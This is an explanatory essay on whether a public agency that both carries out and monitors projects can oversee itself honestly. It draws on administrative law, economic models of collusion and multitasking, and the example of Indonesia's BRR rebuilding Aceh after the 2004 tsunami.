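# Can an agency that both implements and oversees projects police its own work?

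## What counts as an agency overseeing its own work?

Governments often have one body both carry out a programme and check how it is going. An education ministry builds schools and also counts them. An aid agency pays for clinics and later judges whether they did any good. A regulator may investigate a suspected breach of its rules and then decide whether the breach happened. Lawyers, auditors and evaluators have all tried to work out when one body can properly do both jobs, but they do not always mean the same two jobs.

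In a hypothetical case, a flood destroys 10,000 houses and the government sets up a housing agency to replace them. The agency hires the builders, its engineers inspect the houses, and its press office publishes the number completed every month. After two years, the published total is 8,000. Then an engineer finds that 600 of the finished houses have foundations too shallow to withstand another flood, and reports this to a manager. The manager chose the builders and approved both their payments and last month's figure. Nobody from outside the agency has visited the sites.

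The manager may well correct the figure the next morning. But people outside the agency see only the number it chooses to publish, so they cannot tell whether it corrects its figures.

### The jobs, and which of them clash

The housing agency is doing up to six things. It sets standards when it decides how deep a foundation must be. It implements when it chooses sites, hires contractors, spends the money and builds. Monitoring means tracking the work in progress to check whether it follows the plan. Evaluation means judging how well something works, such as whether families moved in and whether the houses stay dry. An audit examines accounts, compliance or performance against stated criteria and ends in a report. Enforcement means imposing consequences, such as a withheld payment or a lost licence.

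The line between audit and evaluation is not sharp. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, distinguishes two kinds of audit in its *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024). Financial audits concern compliance with laws and regulations, while performance audits concern relevance, efficiency and effectiveness. Evaluators use the same three criteria, so an agency could move an awkward question between its audit and evaluation offices by renaming it.

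Monitoring one's own project is ordinary management, and a housing agency that never inspected its building sites would be negligent. The OECD's *Evaluating Development Co-operation* summarises principles that the organisation's aid donors adopted in 1991. The principles make operational staff responsible for monitoring work in progress, and ask for evaluation by independent staff as a complement. The donors were worried about the conflict of interest that arises when managers are "solely responsible for evaluating their own activities", so an agency may evaluate its own work as long as someone else can evaluate it too.

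Being the only judge is a problem because a bad finding counts against the person who makes it. Whether people in that position soften their findings, and why, is a separate and partly empirical question. The other pairs of jobs can be classified by whether they have the same problem.

An agency that implements projects has a conflict of interest if it also sets the standards, because when it is behind schedule it can decide that a house is complete once it has a roof. Auditing its own projects creates a similar conflict, as when an accountant who approved a payment in March reviews that approval in December. Enforcement does too, because to fine a builder for shallow foundations, the agency has to admit that it hired the builder and passed the work, and no one is left to fine the agency. Carrigan and Poole (2015), writing about regulators that also have non-regulatory missions, warned that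 unclear goals make such bodies harder to manage and can reduce their employees' effort, but saw a benefit in being able to share information among missions.

Setting standards and evaluating other people's work against them is a milder case. A body that writes the building code and then tests houses built by others has only the code to defend. If houses that meet the code wash away, the test reflects badly on that body. The conflict is therefore real, but it arises only when the standard itself is at fault.

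### Degrees of separation

Separation of functions means that one person, unit or body carries out a task and a different one judges it. The separation can be more or less complete.

The smallest step is to use different staff under the same head, so that the engineer who inspects a house is never the one who supervised its construction. The US housing department has a rule of this type for its hearings. Under *Separation of functions*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), an official who investigates or prosecutes a case may not advise the judge who decides it, except openly as a witness or as counsel.

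A walled-off unit has its own chief and does not report to the managers it checks. Donors preferred this arrangement in 1991, with a central evaluation unit reporting directly to the minister, the head of the agency or a governing board. US inspectors general, who investigate a federal agency from inside government but outside the agency's management, are a stronger version of this arrangement.

The next kind of overseer is a separate agency with its own head and budget, which in the housing case might be a national buildings inspectorate. It can still share a minister with the housing agency, and that minister may badly want to announce the ten-thousandth house. A body that answers to another branch of government does not have that minister above it. The usual example is a supreme audit institution, a country's highest public auditor, such as the US Government Accountability Office, which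 works for Congress. The last kind is a private third party, such as an engineering firm, accountancy practice or university team that belongs to no part of the state.

This order measures distance from the agency, not honesty. Suppose the housing agency hires a private engineering firm on a one-year contract, gives it a list of 200 houses to visit and keeps the report to itself. Suppose instead that the agency has its own inspection unit, whose chief serves a fixed six-year term, chooses which houses to inspect and publishes every result. The firm is more distant from the agency, but a family about to move in would have much better reason to trust the unit.

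The difference shows in who appoints the checker and can dismiss them, who pays, who controls access to information, and who decides on publication. The table gives the usual arrangements, though particular laws and contracts differ from these considerably.

| Degree of separation | Who appoints? | Who pays? | Who controls access? | Who decides on publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different staff | The agency's managers | The agency | The agency's managers | The agency's managers |
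| Walled-off unit | The agency head, minister or board | The agency, sometimes through a protected budget line | The agency, under a standing rule of access | The unit, or the board that sets its disclosure policy |
| Separate agency | The government | The government, through a separate budget | The law, if it obliges the implementer to open its files | The checking agency, sometimes with its minister |
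| Body answerable to another branch | The legislature, often jointly with the executive | The legislature | The law, usually with a power to demand records | The checker, which reports to the legislature |
| Private third party | Whoever signs the contract | Whoever signs the contract | The contract | The contract |

Professional evaluators already ask similar questions about their own offices. The Evaluation Cooperation Group (ECG), through which the evaluation offices of development banks work together, has a long checklist for units inside an organisation. It covers the hiring, firing, term, performance review and pay of the unit's head. The unit's budget line should follow a clear policy and stay at a set level. The unit should have access to staff, records and project sites, and also to partners and clients, which matters when a contractor holds the real records. The checklist also covers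 whether the board, a committee or management sets the rules on disclosure. Managers may comment on a draft before it reaches the board, but they may not restrict what the report covers.

A unit can pass all of this and still be timid. The checklist covers this under "behavioral independence", where an assessor looks at whether the unit has issued strong and uncompromising reports. That is harder to judge from an organisation chart, but probably more informative.

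The OECD glossary similarly defines an independent evaluation as one that is free from political influence and organisational pressure, has full access to information, and is carried out and reported autonomously. It mentions using outsiders only in a note, as something that often supports independence, alongside funding arrangements and reporting lines. Under this definition, a unit inside an agency can carry out an independent evaluation, and hiring an outside consultant does not guarantee one.

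An inspector can also fall short on one of the four questions while doing well on others. An inspector with a secure post and a generous budget but no right to enter a building site can examine only the paperwork that the builders supply. An inspector who can go anywhere but needs the manager's signature on the report may know all about the 600 houses and be unable to tell anyone who lives in them.

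### The legal root

Lawyers dealt with this problem long before evaluators did. Roman law held that no one should be judge in their own cause, and English law adopted the maxim. In Bonham's Case (1610), the College of Physicians in London had statutory powers to punish people who practised medicine without its licence, and the court held that the College could not be judge, minister and party at once. In *Federalist 10* (1787), one of the essays arguing for the US Constitution, James Madison extended the maxim from individuals to groups, writing that "a body of men" are also "unfit to be both judges and parties".

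The Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, points out that the maxim against judging one's own case applies most clearly when a judge is a named party, and becomes more metaphorical as the interest gets more diffuse. It therefore applies less literally to the housing agency, where each engineer holds only a small share of the agency's interest in a good figure. Vermeule argues more broadly that the maxim is a misleading half-truth. Sometimes no impartial judge exists, so whoever decides will have a stake. In other cases an impartial judge is available, but using one would sacrifice too much money, expertise, independence or energy. On this view, objecting that an agency would be judging itself is never enough. One also has to ask whether the conflict is avoidable and, if so, whether avoiding it would do more good than harm. That seems the right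 way to frame the choice, though it leaves open how often the answer will favour the agency.

American law comes close to a compromise, letting one agency both prosecute and decide cases but separating the employees who do each. Under section 554(d) of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, found in the U.S. Code's *Adjudications*, an employee who investigates or prosecutes a case for a federal agency may not help decide that case or a factually related one, or advise on the decision, except as a witness or as counsel in public proceedings. Investigators and prosecutors also may not supervise the employee who presides over the hearing. In *Grolier Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission*, a federal appeals court described this as an internal separation intended to minimise the unfairness of putting both roles in one agency.

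The rule has large gaps. It does not apply to agency heads, who may approve a charge and later vote on whether it is proven. It also exempts first-time licence applications and disputes over utility rates. Section 554 as a whole excludes decisions that rest solely on inspections, tests or elections, so it would not cover the housing agency's engineers when they pass or fail foundations.

The leading case on whether the Constitution demands more than this is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975). Duane Larkin was a doctor who performed abortions in Milwaukee. Wisconsin's medical examining board, made up of practising physicians, investigated whether he had practised under another name, let an unlicensed doctor operate and split fees. Larkin's lawyer could attend the board's closed hearings but could not cross-examine witnesses. The board then announced a second hearing to decide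 whether to suspend Larkin's licence. A lower court stopped that hearing, reasoning that the board could not fairly rule on charges it had investigated itself.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It held that combining investigation and adjudication does not "without more" violate due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Anyone who objects must overcome a presumption that officials are honest and show that the risk of bias in their case is intolerably high. A judge who had money at stake, or whom a party had personally abused, would meet that test. The Court still called the issue substantial, and noted that Congress had chosen everything from complete separation of the two functions to virtually none. The Wisconsin board had already changed its procedure after losing in the lower court, so that one member investigated each new case and the others stayed out of the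 investigation.

*Withrow* has remained the leading case ever since, but it has been challenged. Vollmer's *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings* argues that *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016) raises a substantial question about one part of the doctrine. In *Williams*, the Supreme Court found a due process violation because a state judge had sat in the appeal of a man whose death sentence the judge had approved seeking years earlier as a prosecutor. The case did not concern agencies, but agency heads also approve charges and then judge them.

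The Court's reasoning in *Withrow* depended on the board being able to clear Larkin without admitting an error, so the case does not give agencies a general licence to oversee themselves. A finding of probable cause means only that there is enough evidence to proceed. The housing manager, however, cannot accept that 600 foundations are too shallow without admitting that last month's figure was wrong and that the agency paid for bad work.

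The U.S. Supreme Court noted this limit in a footnote. It distinguished the case before it from two earlier ones, on revoking parole and probation, in which it had required someone other than the person who made a decision to review it. Letting officials review their own prior decisions, the Court wrote, "raises problems that are not present here". Those problems do arise in the housing agency, and in most public bodies that both run a programme and report on how it went.

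## Why might an agency misreport its own failures, and when might it still be the best judge?

A manager who approved payment for 600 houses with shallow foundations can keep the engineer's report quiet without lying, by asking for a second opinion or leaving the published figure unchanged until the next annual report. Economists and lawyers have described several pressures that push officials to act this way. Officials find it awkward to fault their own decisions, checking competes with work that is easier to measure, inspectors and builders may both prefer silence, and an agency can lose its budget over bad news. These pressures often act together, and a reform that removes one can leave the others in place.

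### Finding fault with one's own decision

In self-review, people judge work that they did, designed or advised on. The housing manager is doing this, because accepting the engineer's report means admitting to having paid for bad work. Foundation measurements are usually somewhat uncertain, since soil settles and two engineers rarely get the same depth. A manager with something to lose will tend to give that uncertainty more weight, so the figure can stay wrong even if nobody intends to deceive anyone.

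For many years, Canada's Department of Transport set aviation safety standards, ran airports and air traffic control, licensed airlines and crews, and also investigated crashes (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010, *The Public Management of Risk*). An investigator who traced a crash to a controller's error or a lax standard would have been blaming their own department. The government eventually gave accident investigation to the independent Canadian Aviation Safety Board.

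A cheaper remedy is to have someone who took no part in the original decision review the case. This stops people from reviewing their own decisions but does little else. The new reviewer may still work alongside the manager, in an agency under pressure to deliver the 10,000 houses it promised its minister.

### Checking competes with building

An agency can also report badly because nobody has spent much time looking. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives an influential account of why. In its model, an employer wants a worker to do several tasks but cannot observe effort, only measures of performance, some much noisier than others. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus at a set rate on each measure. The worker decides how to divide effort among the tasks, and in the main version of the model the burden on the worker depends only on total effort.

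Take an engineer who hurries construction along and also checks its quality. In simplified form, the engineer's payoff is the fixed wage plus

(building rate × building hours) + (checking rate × checking hours) − cost of total hours.

An hour of building takes the engineer as much effort as an hour of checking. If building earns a higher rate, the engineer gains by moving every hour from checking to building, until no checking is done. Real engineers are less extreme, but the higher rate clearly draws them toward building.

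The employer could match the two rates if checking were easy to measure, but it usually isn't. A month with few reported defects may mean that the houses are sound or that the engineer stayed in the office. A bonus based on such a noisy measure makes pay depend partly on luck, so a worker who dislikes risk must be paid extra to accept it. With a single measure, the extra pay in the model equals half the worker's risk aversion, times the square of the bonus rate, times the variance of the measurement error.

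Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the best contract may be a flat wage, even when the employer can measure one of a worker's tasks well. Their main example is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, where critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and writing to drill whatever the test covered. A flat wage works only if people put in some effort without a bonus, which seems a fair assumption about many teachers and engineers.

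Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to redesign the jobs. The employer gives the easily measured tasks to one person and the hard-to-measure tasks to another, then offers strong incentives only to the first. This argument for separating functions does not assume that anyone is dishonest. However, the two needed extra assumptions to make this part of the mathematics tractable, and they acknowledge that one cannot always separate maintaining quality from producing output.

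In *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), the law professor Eric Biber applies the argument to government. He predicts that an agency with several goals will neglect those that are both hard to measure and in the way of measurable ones. The agency still has a reason to catch a bad trench before it delays the whole street, because that helps it finish more houses. It would neglect checking that only slows it down, such as reopening a house already on the completed list.

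Biber's main case is the US Forest Service, which has to produce timber and also protect wildlife. Timber sales are easy to count, while rare animals are hard even to find. There was evidence that, as timber grew more valuable, the Service increasingly redesignated areas it had earlier closed to commercial logging. In 1964 Congress took the decision on wilderness areas away from the agencies. Biber admits that Congress had encouraged the emphasis on timber by asking for higher sales, so the Service may have been giving at least some of its overseers what they wanted.

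On this theory, even an agency that fully shares the public's aims can neglect its checks if its overseers cannot be sure of its motives and reward it for what they can measure. Indonesia's BRR, which both rebuilt Aceh after the 2004 tsunami and monitored the rebuilding, is an obvious place to look for this effect.

### Silence that suits both sides

Suppose an engineer finds that a builder has saved $1,000 by digging a shallow trench. The builder would pay up to $1,000 to keep this out of the report. The bribe would be worth less to the engineer, say $600, because the two must hide a cash payment and a promised job may never appear. An employer who wants the truth must then make an honest report worth at least $600 to the engineer, by rewarding reporting or penalizing concealment.

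The economist Jean Tirole formalised this reasoning in 1986 with a three-level organisation in which a supervisor reports to a principal on an agent who does the work. The supervisor sometimes finds hard evidence about the agent, and can suppress it but not invent it. In models of this kind, the principal does best by paying enough to make every side deal unattractive. This prevents bribery, but the principal bears the cost. According to Hiriart and colleagues, the best institution is the one that minimises the cost of preventing capture, which occurs when a supervisor sides with those it supervises.

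An engineer in an implementing agency can gain from misreporting even without a bribe. If the engineer has a target of 40 finished houses a month, passing a trench that is too shallow helps meet it, and the builder also gets a finished house. The reward for honesty has to outweigh that gain as well as any bribe, and the managers who set the target would have to pay it.

The two can also agree that the engineer will not inspect the work. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended Tirole's model to cover this case, in which the side payment is made before any inspection to prevent it. They found that the principal can ignore this kind of collusion when supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. That condition is harder to meet for foundations, because inspecting them once the walls are up means digging. An engineer who never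 visited also leaves no suppressed evidence for an investigator to find.

### Bad news and the budget

A new manager who had no part in choosing the builder and owes it nothing still has reason to hesitate before cutting the published total from 8,000 houses to 7,400. Newspapers will report the correction, a legislative committee may summon the agency's head, and the finance ministry will remember it when setting next year's budget. In the United States, according to Biber, Congress can punish an agency by holding unpleasant hearings, cutting its money or shrinking its jurisdiction, and the President can block its initiatives or remove its political appointees.

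The incentives politicians can apply to an agency, such as hearings, all take up busy people's time, and Biber notes that they are much less finely tuned than incentives in a private firm. They are therefore likely to fall unfairly on an agency that checks its work, while a neighbouring agency with just as many bad foundations, but no engineer checking them, reports no defects and gets no hearing. Politicians end up punishing agencies for finding defects, and an agency head who notices this has a reason to fund fewer inspections.

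Vague goals make it easier for an agency to misreport its results. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Can managers who wear many hats be trusted*, ambiguity allows managers with several objectives to distort their performance, out of either real confusion or self-preservation. For example, a housing manager who can choose between "houses completed" and "families rehoused" can usually find one that is improving to report.

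Budget pressure sometimes encourages an agency to report failures rather than hide them. An agency that wants a large repair fund has a motive to find shallow foundations, and possibly to find too many. In both cases, the agency's budget interests influence the published number. Giving the inspections to different staff under the same agency head would not change that, because those staff depend on the same budget.

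### The formal case for separate overseers

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, asked whether a government that cannot trust its regulators gains by having more of them. In their model, a firm has private information about its activity, such as its true costs, and the government relies on regulators to uncover it. The regulators will hide what they learn if the firm makes that worthwhile. The government can have one regulator gather all the information, or two who each gather a different part, with a barrier between them.

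A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the barrier helps. A builder finds that the ground is soft, which saves $10 a house. Unless a regulator reports this, the government will pay the hard-ground price. The government will order ten houses if cement is cheap and six if it is expensive, so the regulator's silence is worth $100 or $60 to the builder. A single regulator who knows about both ground and cement can demand the full $100 for staying silent when cement is cheap. A ground inspector who knows nothing about cement, and wants to name a price the builder will accept either way, can ask for only $60. A $60 reward is therefore enough to get an honest report from the inspector, while the single regulator would need $100 when cement is cheap.

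Splitting the information between regulators makes it harder for each to tell how much the firm would pay for silence, so the government can pay less to keep them honest and society is better off. Laffont and Martimort describe separation as a commitment against capture because it gives regulators less discretion to act in socially wasteful ways.

The result depends on three assumptions. The regulators must be self-interested, since an honest one would refuse a bribe without being paid to. They must not share information, because two regulators who pool what they know are in the same position as a single regulator. Laffont and Martimort also take the regulators' ability to find things out as given, so splitting the job does not make either of them worse at it. That last assumption is doubtful for building inspections, because an inspector from outside the agency may well see less.

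They also assume that regulators make only "safe" offers, which the firm will accept whatever its circumstances. Laffont and Martimort found the result robust to changes in the firm's preferences and in the order of events, as long as this condition holds. In the cement example, the saving depends entirely on it. Suppose the ground inspector gambles and asks for $100. If cement is expensive, the builder refuses, but the inspector can still file an honest report and collect the $60 reward. The inspector loses nothing by gambling, so $60 no longer guarantees honesty and the saving disappears. One might reply that a refused demand leaves a witness, which is a good reason to play safe, but real inspectors may not reason that way.

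Hiriart and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument that is closer to the housing case. In their model, one monitor checks whether a firm took proper care before any accident, and another checks after one. A single monitor doing both jobs has a long relationship with the firm and can spread bribes over many occasions, which makes large sums easier to conceal. With two monitors, the firm and the first monitor must worry that the second will uncover both the carelessness and the deal. This works even if both monitors can be bribed. Separation makes capture harder and makes it worthwhile to investigate more often after accidents.

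In related models, dividing authority also has drawbacks. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, finds that having two regulators reduces the profit a firm can extract from its private information, but also moves its output further from the efficient amount. Hiriart and colleagues discuss work by Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny in which several officials who set their bribes independently can end up demanding more in total than one official would. Hemsley (2016), in *Corruption and optimal regulation under common agency*, also finds a trade-off, with separation better when projects are large.

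The choice seems hardest for poor countries. Laffont and Meleu (2001) conclude in *Separation of powers and development* that separation is worth more in developing countries as a defence against corruption, but that the conditions that make it valuable also make it more expensive to put in place. A government rebuilding after a disaster is likely to find separation both more valuable and more expensive.

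### The case for leaving the jobs together

The agency's own engineers know which builder arrived late and which plots flood every spring. They can inspect a foundation trench during the day or two when it is open and, if it is too shallow, stop the concrete and have the builder dig deeper that afternoon. An outside inspector who comes six months later must dig beside a finished wall, then ask someone else for a repair. The outsider also has to travel there, learn the site and draw a separate salary. Vermeule had these losses of expertise and money in mind when he warned against automatically applying the maxim that no one should judge their own case.

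The need for coordination is another reason to keep both roles in one agency. Christopher Carrigan's *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) responds to the reorganisations that followed the Gulf of Mexico oil spill and the US housing crash, when policy-makers tried to sharpen each agency's focus. Carrigan's formal model accepts their premise that people work less well when an agency has several roles and unclear priorities. Keeping the roles together can still be better, because the underlying tasks may need coordinating. Coordination also matters more in the situations where unclear priorities do the most damage, so the agencies that reformers most want to split may be the ones that would lose the most from being split.

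Biber favors separation in principle but expects it to have only a limited role, for much the same reason. Biber writes that it would be silly to have separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same land. They would get in each other's way until somebody set up another agency to coordinate them, and that agency would have all the conflicting goals again.

However, in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), a study of a broad set of US federal agencies, Carrigan found that those with more programmes performed worse, largely because they had to support and restrain the same people. An engineer is in this position when they need a builder to hurry up but may also have to fail the builder's work. But Carrigan warns that separating conflicting missions within an organisation can lead to neglected goals and coordination failures, which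 may undo the benefit.

Insiders' advantages mostly help them find and fix faults, and are little evidence of whether the public will hear about those faults. An agency might be the best judge of its foundations when the aim is to repair them, but a poor source for the number of bad ones. How much this weakness matters depends on how much insiders know that outsiders cannot find out, and on how much of it they pass on.

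### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an agency has built 1,000 houses, and 200 of them are defective. Its own inspectors find 80% of the defective houses, or 160, because they saw the trenches before they were filled. Outside inspectors come later and find 50%, or 100. They report 95% of what they find, so the public learns of 95 defective houses.

The insiders find 160 defective houses and the outsiders report 95, so the insiders do better only if they report more than 95/160, or about 59%, of what they find. In general, the break-even share is the outsiders' reporting rate times their detection rate, divided by the insiders' detection rate, whatever the number of defective houses. This share depends heavily on the outsiders' skill, as the table shows for insiders who always find 160.

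| Defects the outsiders find | Defects the outsiders report | Share the insiders must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (30%) | 57 | 36% |
| 100 (50%) | 95 | 59% |
| 140 (70%) | 133 | 83% |

The share of defects that real insiders report has to be measured, and researchers have tried to do so in field experiments. If it is 50%, the insiders report 80 defects, and the outsiders' count of 95 is better.

The agency could keep its inspectors and have outsiders re-inspect 100 of the 1,000 houses, drawn at random after the insiders have filed their reports. If an insider has hidden a defect in a house, the chance that the outsiders pick that house, spot the defect and report it is 10% × 50% × 95%, or 4.75%. That risk will deter an inspector who thinks only about that house if the penalty for exposure is more than about 21 times what concealment saves. If the outsiders re-inspect 300 houses, the chance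 rises to 14.25%, and a penalty of about seven times the saving is enough.

If the agency as a whole hides 80 defects, it should expect the 100-house sample to expose about four of them, and there is only about a 2% chance that the sample exposes none. A modest sample may do little to deter an engineer who hides one defect, but it is a serious threat to managers who routinely hide defects, so it makes sense to aim the penalty at those managers.

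The outsiders also have to tell hidden defects from honest misses. Even an honest agency missed 40 defects here, and the sample of 100 houses should turn up about two of them. If the agency hid 80 more, the sample should turn up about six. That gap is suggestive, but chance could produce it. With 300 houses the expected counts are about six and seventeen, a gap that is much harder to attribute to chance. The inspectors' original site notes would also help, if the agency has to hand them over.

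Suppose the threat raises the insiders' reporting share from 50% to 75%. They then report 120 defects, and the sample of 100 adds about four more, compared with 95 from outsiders working alone. If an inside inspection costs $10 and an outside one $50, the combination costs $15,000, while sending outsiders to every house costs $50,000. Kofman and Lawarrée make a similar argument in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*. They show that a principal with no incorruptible supervisors can still deter collusion by having two supervisors check each other, and then address the problem that always sending both may cost too much.

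The example treats the insiders' 80% as fixed, but inspectors who do not intend to report a defect may stop looking for it. The outsiders' 50% depends on the agency opening its files and sites to them, and their 95% would be too high if the agency hired them and could decline to rehire them. The example also assumes no false alarms and counts every defect equally, although insiders who hide some defects may well hide the worst.

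It also counts reports but not repairs. If the insiders quietly fixed all 160 defects and published none of them, the public record would be worthless, but 160 families would have sound houses. If outsiders instead published a list of 95 bad houses, and those houses waited two years for a repair budget, the public would have a far better count but the families would be worse off.

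## What happened when one agency rebuilt Aceh and also monitored the rebuilding?

The earthquake and tsunami of 26 December 2004 killed more than 150,000 people in Aceh, an Indonesian province at the northern tip of Sumatra, and displaced an estimated 700,000. Governments, charities and private donors committed about US$7.7 billion to rebuilding the province. According to *Post-Tsunami Aid Effectiveness in Aceh* (Masyrafah and McKeon, 2008), this was the largest reconstruction programme in the developing world at the time. In April 2005 Indonesia's government created BRR, the Rehabilitation and Reconstruction Agency for Aceh and the nearby island of Nias, to run the programme for four years. BRR approved other organisations' projects, kept the public record of progress and also built houses itself.

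### How a coordinator became a builder

BRR's head, Kuntoro Mangkusubroto, was a respected former energy minister who reported directly to the President. At first the agency's main job was to manage and coordinate, which included supervising foreign organisations that had brought their own money. When it became clear that the government would also contribute large sums, eventually about US$2.1 billion, the government widened BRR's mandate to include carrying out projects funded by the state budget. Masyrafah and McKeon write that this work was onerous, and that BRR's attention was soon "firmly on implementation" and less on coordinating others. BRR relied increasingly on a United Nations office to coordinate the charities.

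Henderson and Lee (2011), economists who surveyed Aceh's fishing villages, describe a similar retreat in *Organization of Disaster Aid Delivery*. In their account, BRR saw itself as a clearing house that recorded aid and filled the gaps other organisations left. Some organisations, including the Canadian Red Cross, took two or three years to tell BRR what they were doing.

According to the multitask argument, an agency with several jobs will drift towards the one outsiders can measure. Outsiders could easily measure BRR's spending but had no comparable figure for its coordination. A 2006 procurement study by Indonesia's anti-corruption commission, the KPK, recorded that BRR had spent about 10% of its Rp 3.9 trillion budget for 2005 by the end of that year, and campaigners quoted the figure in the press.

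Overload explains BRR's drift away from coordination about as well as a bias towards countable work does. In its first year BRR was responsible for 945 state-funded projects. The cost of a new house also roughly doubled within about a year, many charities cut the number they had promised, and BRR had to deal with the shortfall, which added to its building work.

BRR also decided how many houses Aceh needed, and raised the target as its information improved. It set a standard house size of 36 square metres, but only after many organisations had designed their houses and started building. So the same agency chose the target, set the standard, built some of the houses and counted the total.

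### The checks inside BRR

Outside organisations that wanted to rebuild something had to send BRR a concept note giving the project's budget, location, planned outputs, milestones and monitoring arrangements. Staff checked that the note was complete, and a fortnightly meeting then decided whether the project met a need and avoided duplication. BRR rarely rejected a proposal. According to Masyrafah and McKeon, it generally left charities to do as they wanted.

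The number of projects alone would have made close scrutiny difficult. By the end of 2007, charities and donors had about 2,040 projects finished or under way. If BRR approved these over two and a half years, each fortnightly meeting had to deal with about 30. The notes still helped BRR see what others were planning and direct its own money to the gaps. But they covered plans, not results, and left out BRR's own projects, which went through the state budget. The KPK added that BRR had no role in checking whether foreign organisations awarded contracts openly, and that it concentrated on whether the work took place.

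BRR tracked results in a public online database called RAN, which it launched in November 2005 with support from the UN's development agency. The software had already been used to track aid in Afghanistan, and BRR added fields for comparing planned outputs with actual ones. Implementers entered their own figures and had to update them every month. Many struggled to supply the required detail, which made the data less credible. BRR also tried to use RAN both to follow money from the original donor through intermediaries and to count physical outputs, which produced duplicate entries. Masyrafah and McKeon conclude that RAN gave BRR a broad but not entirely accurate picture.

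They preferred a simpler tracker that a small World Bank team compiled by hand, and reported that users were glad to have it outside BRR, given the pressure on the agency. Their preference may well be right, but it is partly a self-review, since both worked for the World Bank in Indonesia and McKeon had written about the tracker the year before.

BRR had an advisory board, a supervisory board and an executing agency that did the work. It put its Anti-Corruption Unit inside the executing agency. *The BRR Approach to Transparency and Accountability*, a statement BRR issued in November 2005, calls this a deliberate decision, meant to make ethical administration part of everyday work "rather than being seen as imposed externally". BRR had announced in its September media update, *Indonesia* (2005), that the unit would report directly to Kuntoro.

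The unit reviewed systems, trained staff and investigated complaints. *The BRR Approach to Transparency and Accountability* (2005) reports about 120 complaints in the unit's first two months. About 20% concerned possible corruption or collusion, 18% the handling of tenders and 16% staff performance. BRR gave no breakdown of the rest, but many of the unit's other cases were requests from staff for advice on their own ethical problems.

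Two complaints a day suggests that people knew about the unit and thought it worth approaching. But BRR did not publish how many complaints the unit upheld, which would be a better guide to its honesty. The unit could pass suspected corruption to the KPK, collusion to the competition commission and other crimes to the police, so a case did not have to stay inside BRR. However, its staff answered to the man responsible for finishing the houses on time.

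BRR also had 40 quality assurance experts and 30 national auditors. The auditors both oversaw compliance and advised the teams that awarded contracts, so they could end up reviewing their own advice.

### Two trust funds

Some of the money came from outside the state budget. At the government's request, the World Bank set up the Multi-Donor Fund, which had US$702.6 million from 15 donors by December 2007. The Bank was the fund's trustee, ran its secretariat and co-chaired it with the head of BRR and the European Commission. The Bank also received money from the fund. Masyrafah and McKeon report that some contributors were concerned about the lack of a clear separation of duties to prevent conflicts of interest.

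One could ask the same about BRR. Its head was one of the fund's three chairs, and Henderson and Lee list the fund among BRR's sources of money. So two of the three chairs led or represented organisations that the fund was paying.

The Bank's procurement rules reassured donors, and the fund's steering committee gave contributors a place to question BRR's plans. Some people complained that the fund was slow and blamed its procurement and administrative procedures.

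BRR's own fund, the Aceh-Nias Trust Fund, had no steering committee. BRR could pool gifts from governments, companies and individuals, earmark them as it wished and pay out quickly in an emergency. Masyrafah and McKeon point out that having no committee also meant less oversight, and potentially looser rules than international donors often require. They describe a risk in both funds, not actual misuse. The Multi-Donor Fund still looks like the safer design because, although its chairs had conflicts of interest, the other donors could see the papers and object.

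### Scrutiny from outside

The KPK opened an office in Aceh's capital, Banda Aceh, in September 2005, its only branch in Indonesia at the time. The office could receive complaints but had to forward them to Jakarta, and in its first year it received just over a dozen in writing. Campaign groups told the KPK that few people knew the office existed or how to complain to it. BRR's internal unit seems to have been easier to reach. It had collected about ten times as many complaints in two months, although that total included minor matters.

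The KPK's study also listed 21 complaints about procurement in Aceh. More than half alleged that officials had awarded contracts without a tender. Most of the complaints were about local governments, some were about events before the tsunami, and only one named BRR. That might mean that BRR was cleaner than the local governments, or that people sent their complaints about BRR to BRR itself.

One complaint to the Aceh office alleged misuse of Rp 2.3 billion for renovating the official residence of the province's chief prosecutor, and accused people in both the prosecutors' office and BRR. This was only an allegation, but it is awkward for an agency to pay for work on the home of an official whose office may have to investigate that agency.

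Local governments were another possible check, since they would inherit the roads and clinics. The KPK found that BRR coordinated with them so little that they could not monitor its projects in their own districts. BRR had also borrowed many of their technical staff, who had divided loyalties.

In August 2006 the campaign group Indonesian Corruption Watch alleged irregularities in BRR contracts worth about Rp 23.8 billion, or US$2.2 million according to the Jakarta Post's *Aceh agency in graft dispute* (2006). The contracts were for office equipment, a media consultant and the printing of three reports on BRR's own progress. The group suspected that a BRR deputy's ties to the media firm had won it the contract, and said the printing cost far more than normal. A businessman connected to the firm replied that it had taken part in a tender and that any closeness came from working together afterwards.

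The Attorney General's Office said it was reviewing the allegations and prosecutors in Aceh were investigating the printing contracts. BRR said it appreciated the findings, would use them to improve its internal controls, and was open to a thorough investigation. It is unclear whether any charges followed.

A second set of allegations came in February 2009, two months before BRR closed. Gerak Aceh, a local anti-corruption group, claimed that at least Rp 100 billion of government reconstruction money had been lost to corruption, according to the Jakarta Globe's *Tsunami Rebuilding Dogged By Corruption, Aceh Watchdog Reveals* (2009). The group said it had identified 80 problem contractors between 2005 and 2008. In one case, three companies with contracts for 799 houses withdrew Rp 20.5 billion and abandoned the work, and the cheques they had left as deposits bounced. In another, BRR had bought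 steel roof frames for 3,015 houses, but the frames did not match the specification and were now junk.

Gerak's list also drew on audits by the BPKP, the government's own financial auditor. The audits found suspected losses of Rp 5.4 billion on school laboratory equipment and smaller sums on a road, a mangrove project and the planning of health facilities. The BPKP was separate from BRR, but both answered to the President.

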